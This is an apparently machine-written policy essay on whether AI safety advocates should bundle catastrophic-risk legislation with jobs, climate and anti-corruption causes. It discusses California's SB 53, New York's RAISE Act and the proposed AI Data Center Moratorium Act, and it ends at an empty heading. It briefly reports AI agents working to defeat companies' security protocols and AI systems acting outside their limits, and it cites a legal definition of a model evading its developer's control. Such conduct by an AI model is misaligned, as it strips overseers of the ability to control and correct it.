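# Issue bundling and the durability of public support for AI safety policy

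## What bundling is and what would count as lasting support

Issue bundling is the practice of tying one political demand to others, usually in the hope that people who care little about the first will support it for the sake of the rest. People who want laws against catastrophic AI risk, meaning disasters with mass casualties or vast damage that advanced AI systems might cause or help someone cause, disagree about whether to bundle. They can campaign on that danger alone, or join it to issues that more voters already worry about, such as jobs, the environment and the political influence of large companies. Supporters of bundling expect it to produce a lasting majority. Critics expect the added issues to bring in their own opponents, so that support splits by party and weakens when the laws are attacked. Most of the laws, polls and experiments that bear on the dispute are American, as are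 most of the people involved.

### Messages, measures and groups

Campaigners use "bundling" to mean combining messages, combining measures in a bill, or combining groups. The difference is easier to see with a single demand, such as a law requiring the developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to shut them down quickly.

Suppose a group campaigns only for that law, but its advertisements are about layoffs. The group argues that companies racing to replace workers will not fit an off switch unless they are forced to. The group has changed the frame, which is the consideration a message puts first when it describes an issue. The bill still doesn't mention employment, and no union has joined the campaign.

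Suppose a senator puts the shutdown duty and a retraining fund for laid-off workers in the same bill, and only AI safety groups campaign for it, talking about loss of control. That is a policy bundle, a single bill that joins measures on different problems so that people must accept or reject them together.

A nurses' union, a parents' association and an AI safety group might instead all endorse a bill that contains only the shutdown duty, and all talk about catastrophe. They would form a broad coalition, meaning an alliance of groups with different main concerns behind a shared demand, but they would have only one measure and one message.

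These forms of bundling can go wrong in different ways. A campaign can change its frame cheaply and within a week, but workers who responded to the layoffs advertisement get nothing from the frame once the bill passes. A retraining fund gives them practical help, but it also gives people who dislike such funds a reason to vote against the off switch. Coalition partners bring members and money, but also demands that may grow.

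Climate policy researchers already distinguish framing a policy from bundling it with others. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) note that earlier work had found gains from stressing side benefits such as public health, and that bundling goes further by combining seemingly separate policies. They also distinguish bundling from the older Washington strategy of deals between party leaders, which may join unrelated provisions too. The dealmakers want votes from both parties' politicians, whereas the bundlers (the Green New Deal is the best-known case) want a mass movement that includes people who do not think of themselves as environmentalists. Bergquist and colleagues accept that this could alienate centrists or conservatives.

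Real laws mix these kinds of bundling. California's main law on catastrophic AI risk, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a small policy bundle because it also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and reserves three of the consortium's 14 seats for labour organisations. The CalCompute part takes effect only if the state funds it. SB 53 also had a modest coalition behind it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic fairness, and two organisations concerned with AI, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

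### What catastrophic-risk rules require

Advocates of catastrophic-risk rules usually want required safety testing, prompt incident reporting and a guaranteed ability to shut a model down. The laws passed so far require less.

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did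 it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Layoffs, electricity bills and campaign donations fall outside this definition, so any link to them has to come from the campaign or from extra clauses.

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce these risks, and must follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employee whistleblowers, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require any particular test, nor does it require developers to be able to shut a model down.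 Companies set their own thresholds and are accountable for breaking them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks on which lawmakers can base later policy.

New York's equivalent is the Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Legislature's *A. 9449*, the amendment that rewrote the act, defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, charges large developers for its running costs, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

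SB 53 took effect in 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and the RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that developers could already register and that Attorney General Letitia James had announced an enforcement team. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. That report calls mandated transparency the right starting point, so disclosure rules, at least, have some support on both sides.

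In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown ability, safety testing and yearly outside audits. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom revived the "kill switch" idea in September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems acting outside their limits. On November 18, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The day before, Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, had found no rule in force that sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. This gap makes public opinion harder to interpret, because someone who approves of "AI safety laws" may be approving of published frameworks and incident forms. A shutdown duty would cost companies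 more and probably face more opposition.

### Why the benefit is hard to see

A worker who gets a retraining grant knows about it, but nobody notices when a preventive law saves them from an engineered epidemic. After ten years without a disaster, voters cannot easily tell whether the law worked or the danger was never serious. The law's costs are much easier to see, because they fall on a handful of companies that know exactly what compliance takes.

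The existing laws add to the problem because California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The California Legislature's stated reason, that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, is fair. But near misses are about the best visible evidence that a preventive law is working, and the public will learn of them mainly through anonymised totals in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

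Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also give psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. This part of their case borrows from general psychology, and they have to explain why the 1983 film *The Day After* did move opinion on nuclear war. They answer that audiences in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Events may be narrowing that difference. Newsom's executive order cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols.

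### How opinion turns into political weight

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, regardless of which side they take. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Those figures predate the incidents of 2026 and may understate AI's ranking now. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that officials and lobbyists settle policy when the public is not paying attention, and this argument does not depend on the exact figures. Much of bundling's appeal is that it promises to give a low-ranking issue the weight of a high-ranking one.

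A party cue is a sign that a party or its leaders favour or oppose a policy, which voters use as a shortcut to their own view. Few people hold a considered opinion on a 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, but they can quickly form a view if they know who supports it. In their climate experiment, Bergquist and colleagues told respondents who sponsored each package, because people would otherwise have guessed. Respondents preferred a bill with sponsors from both parties to one with only Democratic sponsors, and Republicans accounted for the whole difference.

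Issue polarisation is the gap between the two parties' support for one policy. It can grow while overall support barely changes. Suppose 70 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans favour mandatory incident reporting, and a year later the figures are 88 and 40. If the parties are of equal size, overall support has slipped from 65 to 64 per cent, so a headline poll would show almost no change. But the gap has grown from 10 points to 48, and the policy now depends on which party wins elections.

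Policy feedback is the effect of an enacted law on later politics. A law can, for example, create groups that defend or attack it. California's new scheme for certifying independent AI auditors could eventually create an industry with a commercial interest in more auditing. New York's yearly charge on developers could lead those companies to object to the charge.

### Four tests of durability

Durable support is support that survives time, organised opposition, a change of party in power and the public's experience of living under the law. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that support will pass the others.

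Persistence over time is the easiest part of lasting support to check, but researchers often skip it. A message's effect may wear off within a month, so the useful evidence comes from surveys that return to the same people or polls that repeat the same question over years. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose parts vary at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each part. These experiments do not normally track opinion over time. Bergquist and colleagues surveyed 2,476 Americans once each in the summer of 2019. Their design can measure how widely a package appeals on first hearing, which matters, but it provides little evidence of how long that appeal lasts.

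Organised opposition brings counter-frames, messages that put a rival consideration first, such as the risk that the rules will hand the lead to China or drive employers out of the state. Experiments that show people both sides' messages give some idea of whether support survives. Lobbying fights and election campaigns give a better idea, because opponents choose their own best arguments and spend real money. Opponents can also win concessions without defeating a bill. California's SB 53 passed, but an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly lists what it lost to meet objections, including independent audits that would have begun in 2030. The revenue threshold for a large developer also rose from $100 million to $500 million. Judging durability therefore requires checking whether support held for a bill's contents as well as its title.

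No AI law of this kind has yet survived a change in the governing party, since Newsom and Hochul are both Democrats and their laws are new. The closest evidence comes from other fields, especially climate, and from current polls on whether Republicans and Democrats already differ. Federal law can also threaten a state law by preempting it, which means overriding state law on the same subject. Under one of its clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

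SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so evidence about what happens after enactment has to come from studies of older laws. The comparison is imperfect because some of those laws, such as those providing pensions and health insurance, give people tangible benefits, which a rule against catastrophe does not. A law's survival is also an imperfect sign of public support. A law can last because nobody is paying attention, or a determined lobby can get it repealed while most voters still like it.

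## The case for joining AI safety to jobs, the environment and anti-corruption

People who favour bundling think the public already agrees that AI should have rules. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reported a poll on principles drawn up by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. The poll found that 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Few people would tell a pollster they disagreed, and the case for bundling starts from the fact that such a figure does not measure salience, or how much the issue matters to people compared with others.

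### Agreement without pressure

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, is the most prominent politician to make that case. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, he notes that 74 per cent of Americans think the government does too little to regulate AI. He blames money for Congress's failure to do anything meaningful, saying the industry has spent more than $185 million to keep Congress from acting.

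Alex McCoy, who heads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that a cause that relies on persuasion will always lose to the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies that can lend it power. McCoy also expects Congress to legislate on AI whatever safety groups do, and expects the organised groups that take part to shape the law. If that is right, a safety group that stays out of the alliance will have little say over the bill that passes.

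Catastrophic risk starts from a weak position in public opinion. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey cited by Transformer, respondents in every demographic group ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI. Campaigners also point to message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues and by Social Change Lab, a British research group, as evidence that more immediate harms persuade more people. But California and New York have both passed catastrophic-risk rules without a mass movement behind them, so John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, overstates the case when he says that colleagues who refuse to campaign on immediate harms are "not getting anywhere".

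### Groups that already have members

In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer. By that month, more than 100 local communities had enacted moratoriums on data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both Democrats and Republicans were leading efforts to pause construction.

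Part of the difference is that a family worried about its electricity bill or the noise next door can go to a county meeting, and the county can halt the project, but no county decides whether a company may train a more dangerous model. The neighbours who object may also have no settled politics. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes a protest against the data center company CoreWeave. The protest's local organiser, Spaziani, claimed no allegiance to left or right and credited CoreWeave with "connecting people from all different walks of life".

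Unions bring staff, dues and lobbying experience. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, published a statement on AI and workers whose signatories include the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and three groups that work on AI policy: the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Parents RISE! support the Future of Life Institute's own declaration of 33 principles, as do Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute booked the two men for a September 2026 event in Washington, along with clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

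Signing a statement takes little effort, though, and a union can endorse 33 principles without ever lobbying for a shutdown duty. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* lists much the same groups and finds it unclear whether they can unite, because they disagree about what the threat is.

### Several harms, a few companies

Bundlers reply that the causes belong together because the same few companies produce all the harms. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* that a few very powerful companies openly want to build superintelligence, which could by definition replace every human job. On this account, mass unemployment and loss of control would both result from the same business plan. McCoy calls job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centers "symptoms"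 of a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the socialist version, in which AI is the most extreme case yet of the wealthy gathering power at everyone else's expense.

In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor quotes Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, saying of AI companies' lobbying that "the story of AI is a story of corruption." If industry money explains why Congress has no rule on either AI help with bioweapons or chatbots for children, anti-corruption measures that weaken that influence would help with both.

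In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) wants regulators to reduce concentration in the AI industry by keeping chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers under separate ownership. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of global cloud computing. Tran expects this goal to unite people who fear extinction with sceptics who regard AI as a normal technology, since the two groups have a common stake even though they share no ideology.

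Some rules can serve more causes than others. A federal office that had to approve models before release could check them both for weapons advice and for conversations that encourage self-harm. A rule about who pays for new power lines would address neither problem. Breaking up the largest companies might leave more developers racing each other, which people worried about catastrophe would see as a setback. So the common source of these groups' concerns is a good reason for them to back one another, but a weaker reason to put all their demands in one bill. Data centers are a more promising overlap, because they increase electricity demand and supply the computing power for more capable models.

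### Widening the fight

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider supplied the theory behind this strategy in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He compared politics to a street fight with a crowd around it, and argued that the outcome depends mostly on how far the crowd gets involved and on which side. The winning side therefore wants to keep the fight private, while the losing side wants to pull in bystanders. By this logic, a few AI companies can expect to beat a few nonprofits in a quiet argument over reporting deadlines, but have more to fear from an argument about everybody's electricity bill.

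The Green New Deal, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced as a House resolution in 2019, followed similar reasoning when it joined emissions cuts to guaranteed jobs and health care. Some of its campaigners have since moved into AI campaigning. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* names Jeremy Ornstein as an organiser of an early Humans First meeting. Ornstein rose to prominence in the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group that campaigned for the Green New Deal.

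Advocates can also point to how fast the idea of a data center moratorium spread. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national one in October 2025, and one of its directors told the Inquirer that people mostly dismissed it out of hand. In December more than 200 groups signed a letter asking Congress for a moratorium, and Sanders became the first lawmaker to back them. In July 2026 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that AI must have guardrails or construction should halt (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). By November leading and incoming House Democrats were calling for a national moratorium (News From The States, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*).

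More people did join the fight, but those members of Congress are all on one side. Schattschneider also saw that newcomers change what a fight is about. Advocates of bundling hope for a fight between the public and a few billionaires, but their critics expect one between Democrats and Republicans. Even Cohen (2026), who praises opposition to data centers for aligning red and blue communities, presents it in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* as a way to broaden the Democratic coalition.

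### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the fullest example of a bundled AI bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Sanders's office described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" and to let democracy catch up. The bill's opening findings cite Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, and the personal fortunes of five billionaires.

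The Act would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day it became law. It would cover any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The halt would slow the growth of computing power, but existing centers could keep running, so companies could still train new models on the machines they have.

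Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more further laws that met all of these conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

| Concern | What the later laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety and privacy | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity |
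| Workers' share of the gains | Policies prevent job displacement by AI, and the American people share in the wealth that AI companies generate |
| Electricity prices | New or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' bills |
| Environment | They do not worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment |
| Local control and public money | Affected communities can approve or reject each site, and no site receives a government subsidy |
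| Labour standards | Each site creates union jobs with prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labour agreements |

Under the Act, building would stay frozen until Congress had dealt with job displacement, climate and union labour as well as the approval of AI products, which is probably the condition that matters most to safety groups. Enacting product approval alone would not end the freeze, so the Act is an unusually strict policy bundle. It is also more a way to put pressure on Congress than a set of safety rules, since a future Congress would have to write the approval system.

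That system would go further on catastrophic risk than California's SB 53, which lets companies release models without anyone's permission. But the Act's wording covers products at the point of release, so it seems to exclude models that a company is still training or uses only in-house. It also does not mention shutdown ability or incident reporting.

Anti-corruption shapes the Act's message more than its measures, which would not limit campaign donations or lobbying. The provisions closest to anti-corruption measures are the ban on subsidies and the quarterly public reports from the Energy Department, which would have to list each data center's financial vehicles, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and job numbers.

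The bill's last section would have the Commerce Department block exports of chips, servers and related equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office says the clause is meant to end a race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet". It also gives the sponsors a partial reply to the Democratic senator John Fetterman, who objected that a moratorium would help hand China the lead (Daly 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*), though China could still build with its own chips. If "comparable" means laws on wealth-sharing and community consent as well as on safety, few allies would qualify for exports either.

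Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or H.R. 9442, on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Its operative provisions match the Senate's, and its text keeps the phrase "the future of humanity". The summary in her House office's press release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". This may be only an editor's choice, since the release also quotes Ocasio-Cortez on the "existential harm" of AI, but it shows how easily catastrophic risk can be left out when a bundle is summarized.

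### Shared concerns and side roads

Supporters of bundling want different things from it, and Senator Bernie Sanders appears to share all of the bundled concerns. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a February 2026 statement from his Senate office, he cited environmental harm, mass job losses and the danger of AI escaping human control as reasons for a halt. He has also put forward parts of the bundle separately. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reported a June bill for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock, and a September bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the second bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention wages or power bills, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sanders raises extinction only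 to promote a labour agenda.

Other backers care about only one part. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for the public to send to lawmakers, supports the Act because of electricity costs, water and climate, and does not mention catastrophe. Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman from California who appeared with Bernie Sanders, would rather "steer" AI than halt construction, according to *Slow this thing down*, from Sanders's Senate office.

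Sherman has the opposite priorities from Food & Water Watch. "My primary concern is x-risk [existential risk]," Sherman told Transformer, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." In practice, that means reaching out to parents and to people with a data center behind the school.

Opponents call groups like this fronts, and their main example is Humans First. David Sacks, an investor who helped shape the Trump administration's AI policy, dismissed the group as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, calls it a fake grassroots movement built by people from effective altruism. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through quantitative reasoning, steered much early money and talent into AI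 safety.

Some facts support the accusers. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported that Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety. The group brought left and right together in a New York church hall in March 2026. A month later, according to the Examiner, it relaunched as a group of grassroots conservatives under Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader. By June it was planning protests against data centers in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Such a quick change of political identity invites suspicion that the group chose the new one for effect.

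None of this makes the grievances false. Whether a household's electricity bill rises doesn't depend on what a protest leader privately fears most. Coalitions have long joined people with different motives behind one demand, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman on the safety side of this alliance, compared this one to the French resistance. Sherman, at least, is open about the order of priorities, so partners can judge the bargain. The charge is stronger when a group doesn't disclose its origins and leaves opponents or reporters to reveal them. At the CoreWeave protest, Spaziani had to answer journalists' questions about the national group co-hosting the event, and learned that day that Kremer had helped organise the rally of January 6, 2021.

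If Congress offered pre-release approval on its own, campaigners like Sherman would have most of what they wanted. Whether they kept supporting the unions and neighbours would then be a harder test of their sincerity.

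## The case for keeping catastrophic risk separate

Critics of bundling think AI safety groups should ask for a narrow law of that kind from the start. They agree that the law should be kept separate from other causes but disagree about who should campaign for it. Some want a disciplined movement that talks about nothing else, while others want many separate groups, each belonging to a different political camp.

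### One cause per advocate

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, begins with a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute, while also posting constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but listeners will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has time for other issues, and will start to treat it as one more political cause.

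The essayist accepts that safety advocates have to engage in politics, because they ask governments to license models and sign treaties with rivals. The essay calls those demands "load-bearing" and opinions on immigration, the Middle East or housing "hobby politics". The essayist argues that each of these opinions uses up credibility the whole movement shares, so safety organisations should take no position on other subjects, prominent figures should keep their pet causes to themselves, and the movement should work to win champions in both parties.

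The main evidence is climate change, where a message about saving the planet for everyone's children did not prevent a partisan split. The essayist blames industries that spent decades portraying the cause as left-wing, remedies that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who also took up every other cause, which confirmed Republicans' suspicion that climate policy came bundled with the rest of the left's agenda. But campaigning only on climate would have removed only the third of these causes. The movement would still have faced the fossil fuel lobby and would still have asked for regulation.

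Opponents use advocates' opinions on other issues against them. Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* in September 2026. The article criticised METR, an organisation that tests AI models, partly because its chief executive had advocated open borders. It also brought up an AI safety researcher's past support for special censorship measures against Donald Trump. Neither opinion affects whether METR's tests are sound. But the article also attacked METR for its closeness to Anthropic and to RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government. If METR's chief executive had never expressed a view on borders, METR would have avoided only one of several criticisms.

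The examples in *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* are remote from AI, so its argument counts more clearly against posts about zoning than against a clause on AI layoffs. In the comments, the essayist does address harms closer to AI, arguing that deepfakes and the like are nasty but fundamentally different from something that might end the world. One reader answered that AI would most likely kill everyone by first giving a few people dictatorial power. If so, breaking up concentrated power is part of the safety case, and some of what the essayist would cut belongs in it.

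### Many advocates for one narrow measure

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has made the most detailed case against bundling in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Leicht argues that safety is a poor subject for a mass movement because the useful demands keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now have an obsolete demand. Members also cannot see whether they are making progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but there is no such count for extinction risk. Leicht therefore expects people who joined out of anger at big companies or worry about jobs to steer the movement towards goals they can see, until it becomes an "everything bagel" of populist commitments.

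Leicht also thinks organised campaigning can devalue existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits this to lawmakers' belief that the opposition voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon was genuine. Politicians don't much need the votes of 5,000 activists, but they may see the group as a sign of what millions think, and will stop if they learn that a funder assembled it.

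Leicht instead proposes a mix of groups that each speak for a particular constituency, following the example of Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Encode also sponsored California's SB 53, so a group can apparently build credibility on one issue and use it on another without putting both in one bill.

By the summer of 2026 there was another reason to want many groups. Staff at AI companies were about to become rich as their employers went public, and Leicht, in *The Flood*, expected some of them to spend heavily on politics through a handful of safety organisations. A right-wing presidential candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist might be eager to hear about the dangers, but not from anyone with ties to the companies. An AI bill needs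 60 votes in the Senate, so Leicht wants somebody to make the case for safety in each camp's own terms. If the groups are separate enough, they can fight over the rest of the bill while the safety part stays intact.

Leicht's advice conflicts with the one-cause rule. Hawks may listen to a hawkish security group partly because it shares their other opinions, which the LessWrong essay would call hobby politics. The essay partly concedes the point by asking for champions in both parties, since senators have opinions on everything. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was to join Bernie Sanders and Bannon at a September event, which also fits Leicht's picture better. Sanders's and Bannon's followers know where each man stands on immigration, and that may be why they trust him on AI.

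Separate groups can still be accused of being fake if the same few hundred AI employees fund all of them. Leicht replies that groups with real disagreements look less like an influence campaign, but this works only as long as the donors tolerate those disagreements. Leicht accepts this and tells funders that they cannot both hire credible political operatives and control their tactics.

### Partners' enemies and partners' vetoes

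Both versions rely on the idea that an ally's opponents become your own. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025), Leicht described a choice between allying with workers and allying with the AI industry. Safety advocates could ally with workers whose jobs AI threatens, as they did when they sought the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for California's SB 1047. That would make it harder to present safety to officials such as David Sacks as part of a pro-technology programme. If they sided with the industry instead, they would suffer when voters turned against AI.

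Unions disagree with one another. *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?* (Arnet, 2026) reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers opposes moratoriums on data centers, which leaves some Democrats caught between a union they need and a public that dislikes data centers. A bill that halts construction to please labour therefore draws opposition from within labour.

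Leicht acknowledges that neutrality has drawbacks. If a safety measure helps neither side of the main political fight, perhaps no politician will put effort into passing it, and Leicht doubts that costly measures such as a development slowdown could pass through private negotiation based on expert consensus. A single organisation that takes sides can also undermine every other organisation's claim to neutrality.

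Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, suggests another way to get attention. Alfour, who came up with the campaign group ControlAI's plan to tell lawmakers about extinction risk directly, argues that most policymakers and members of the public have never heard the argument, and that safety organisations worry too much about looking respectable. If that is right, advocates can gain a good deal by speaking plainly, without having to placate partners. But a lawmaker who has heard about extinction risk still needs a reason to put it ahead of issues like electricity bills.

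Partners can also block a compromise. Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft that would have turned the strongest state safety rules into federal law in exchange for preempting many other state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Leicht thinks most of their allies, including unions and child safety groups, would refuse any deal that gave up state laws for narrow safety gains, because those laws protect the things they care about. He also fears that other lawmakers who take catastrophe seriously but disagree with the coalition about copyright or privacy may conclude that offering a trade will bring attack ads.

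The other side can fairly reply that the alliance that made the deal impossible in 2026 had formed to defeat the moratorium on state laws, and that a group that drops its partners at the first good offer will not have them for the next fight. The safety groups also expected better terms later, as public concern grew, and Leicht calls their choice reasonable. Whether they were right depends on how quickly the danger grows, since waiting helps only if no catastrophe happens first.

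Leicht also gives the strongest general argument against his own position. On this argument, Democrats will drive technology regulation, and no Democrat can win an election or build a majority while opposing labour, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. Safety advocates must therefore join that coalition or give up on politics. Leicht answers that money has limited power in bitter contests, and points to the defeat of a well-funded safety champion in a New York primary. He would rather spend money on getting someone in every camp to care about the issue than spend more on one side.

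This answers a claim about money, but the objection is mainly about votes. If a union can tell thirty Democratic senators to oppose a bill, the sponsor needs the union however the campaign is funded. Leicht's stronger point is the Senate's 60-vote threshold, because a bill that satisfies every Democratic constituency may still need Republican votes. Sponsors may need both unions and Republicans, in which case separate advocates would help win Republican votes but do little to win union support.

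Leicht also warns that concentrated safety spending invites counterspending and that opponents can derail it with a fraction of the money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the main industry-backed super PAC received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while safety groups had become a major source of election money. Industry donors were not rushing to pay for a counterattack, though by Leicht's account even a poorly funded one could do damage.

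### When protecting jobs and halting AI conflict

People who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction may both want to stop AI but want different activities stopped. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht considers what would happen at 10 per cent unemployment. Voters would be angry that AI systems were suddenly everywhere, so politicians would restrict deployment, meaning the use of AI in workplaces and products. They would have much less reason to restrict development, the training of more capable models.

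AI companies could obey such a law and still use their best models in-house to build better ones. For anyone worried about catastrophe, this could be worse than no law. The scenarios Leicht finds most frightening involve internal models, which thieves might steal or a company might lose control of. The public would also have less chance to notice problems early.

A halt to development could in turn hurt workers. It would not help people whose employers already have AI good enough to replace them, and Leicht expects an indefinite halt to crash the stock market and derail the American economy. Even the milder, coordinated slowdown that he thinks might work would shift computing capacity from training new models to running existing ones. That would presumably make today's AI cheaper and more widely available, and so harder for workers to compete with.

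Sanders's supporters can answer that leaders of some of the largest American unions met with him and backed the call for a pause in AI development until workers have adequate safety nets, as Wilkins reports in *Injury to One*. Safety nets would also help people who lost work because of the pause, so the two demands can support each other. Leicht agrees that a broad populist base, along with some moderates, might support slowing data center construction, which would hold back both AI development and deployment.

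The partners would be more likely to disagree about when to end the construction freeze. Congress could give workers generous safety nets before anyone knew how to control a more capable model, or researchers could solve control while laid-off workers still had nothing. Requiring laws on both before construction resumes, as Sanders's moratorium bill does, keeps the partners together, but either problem could then prolong the freeze. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht, doubted that a pause imposed to protect jobs would ever end.

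### Agreeing on a word

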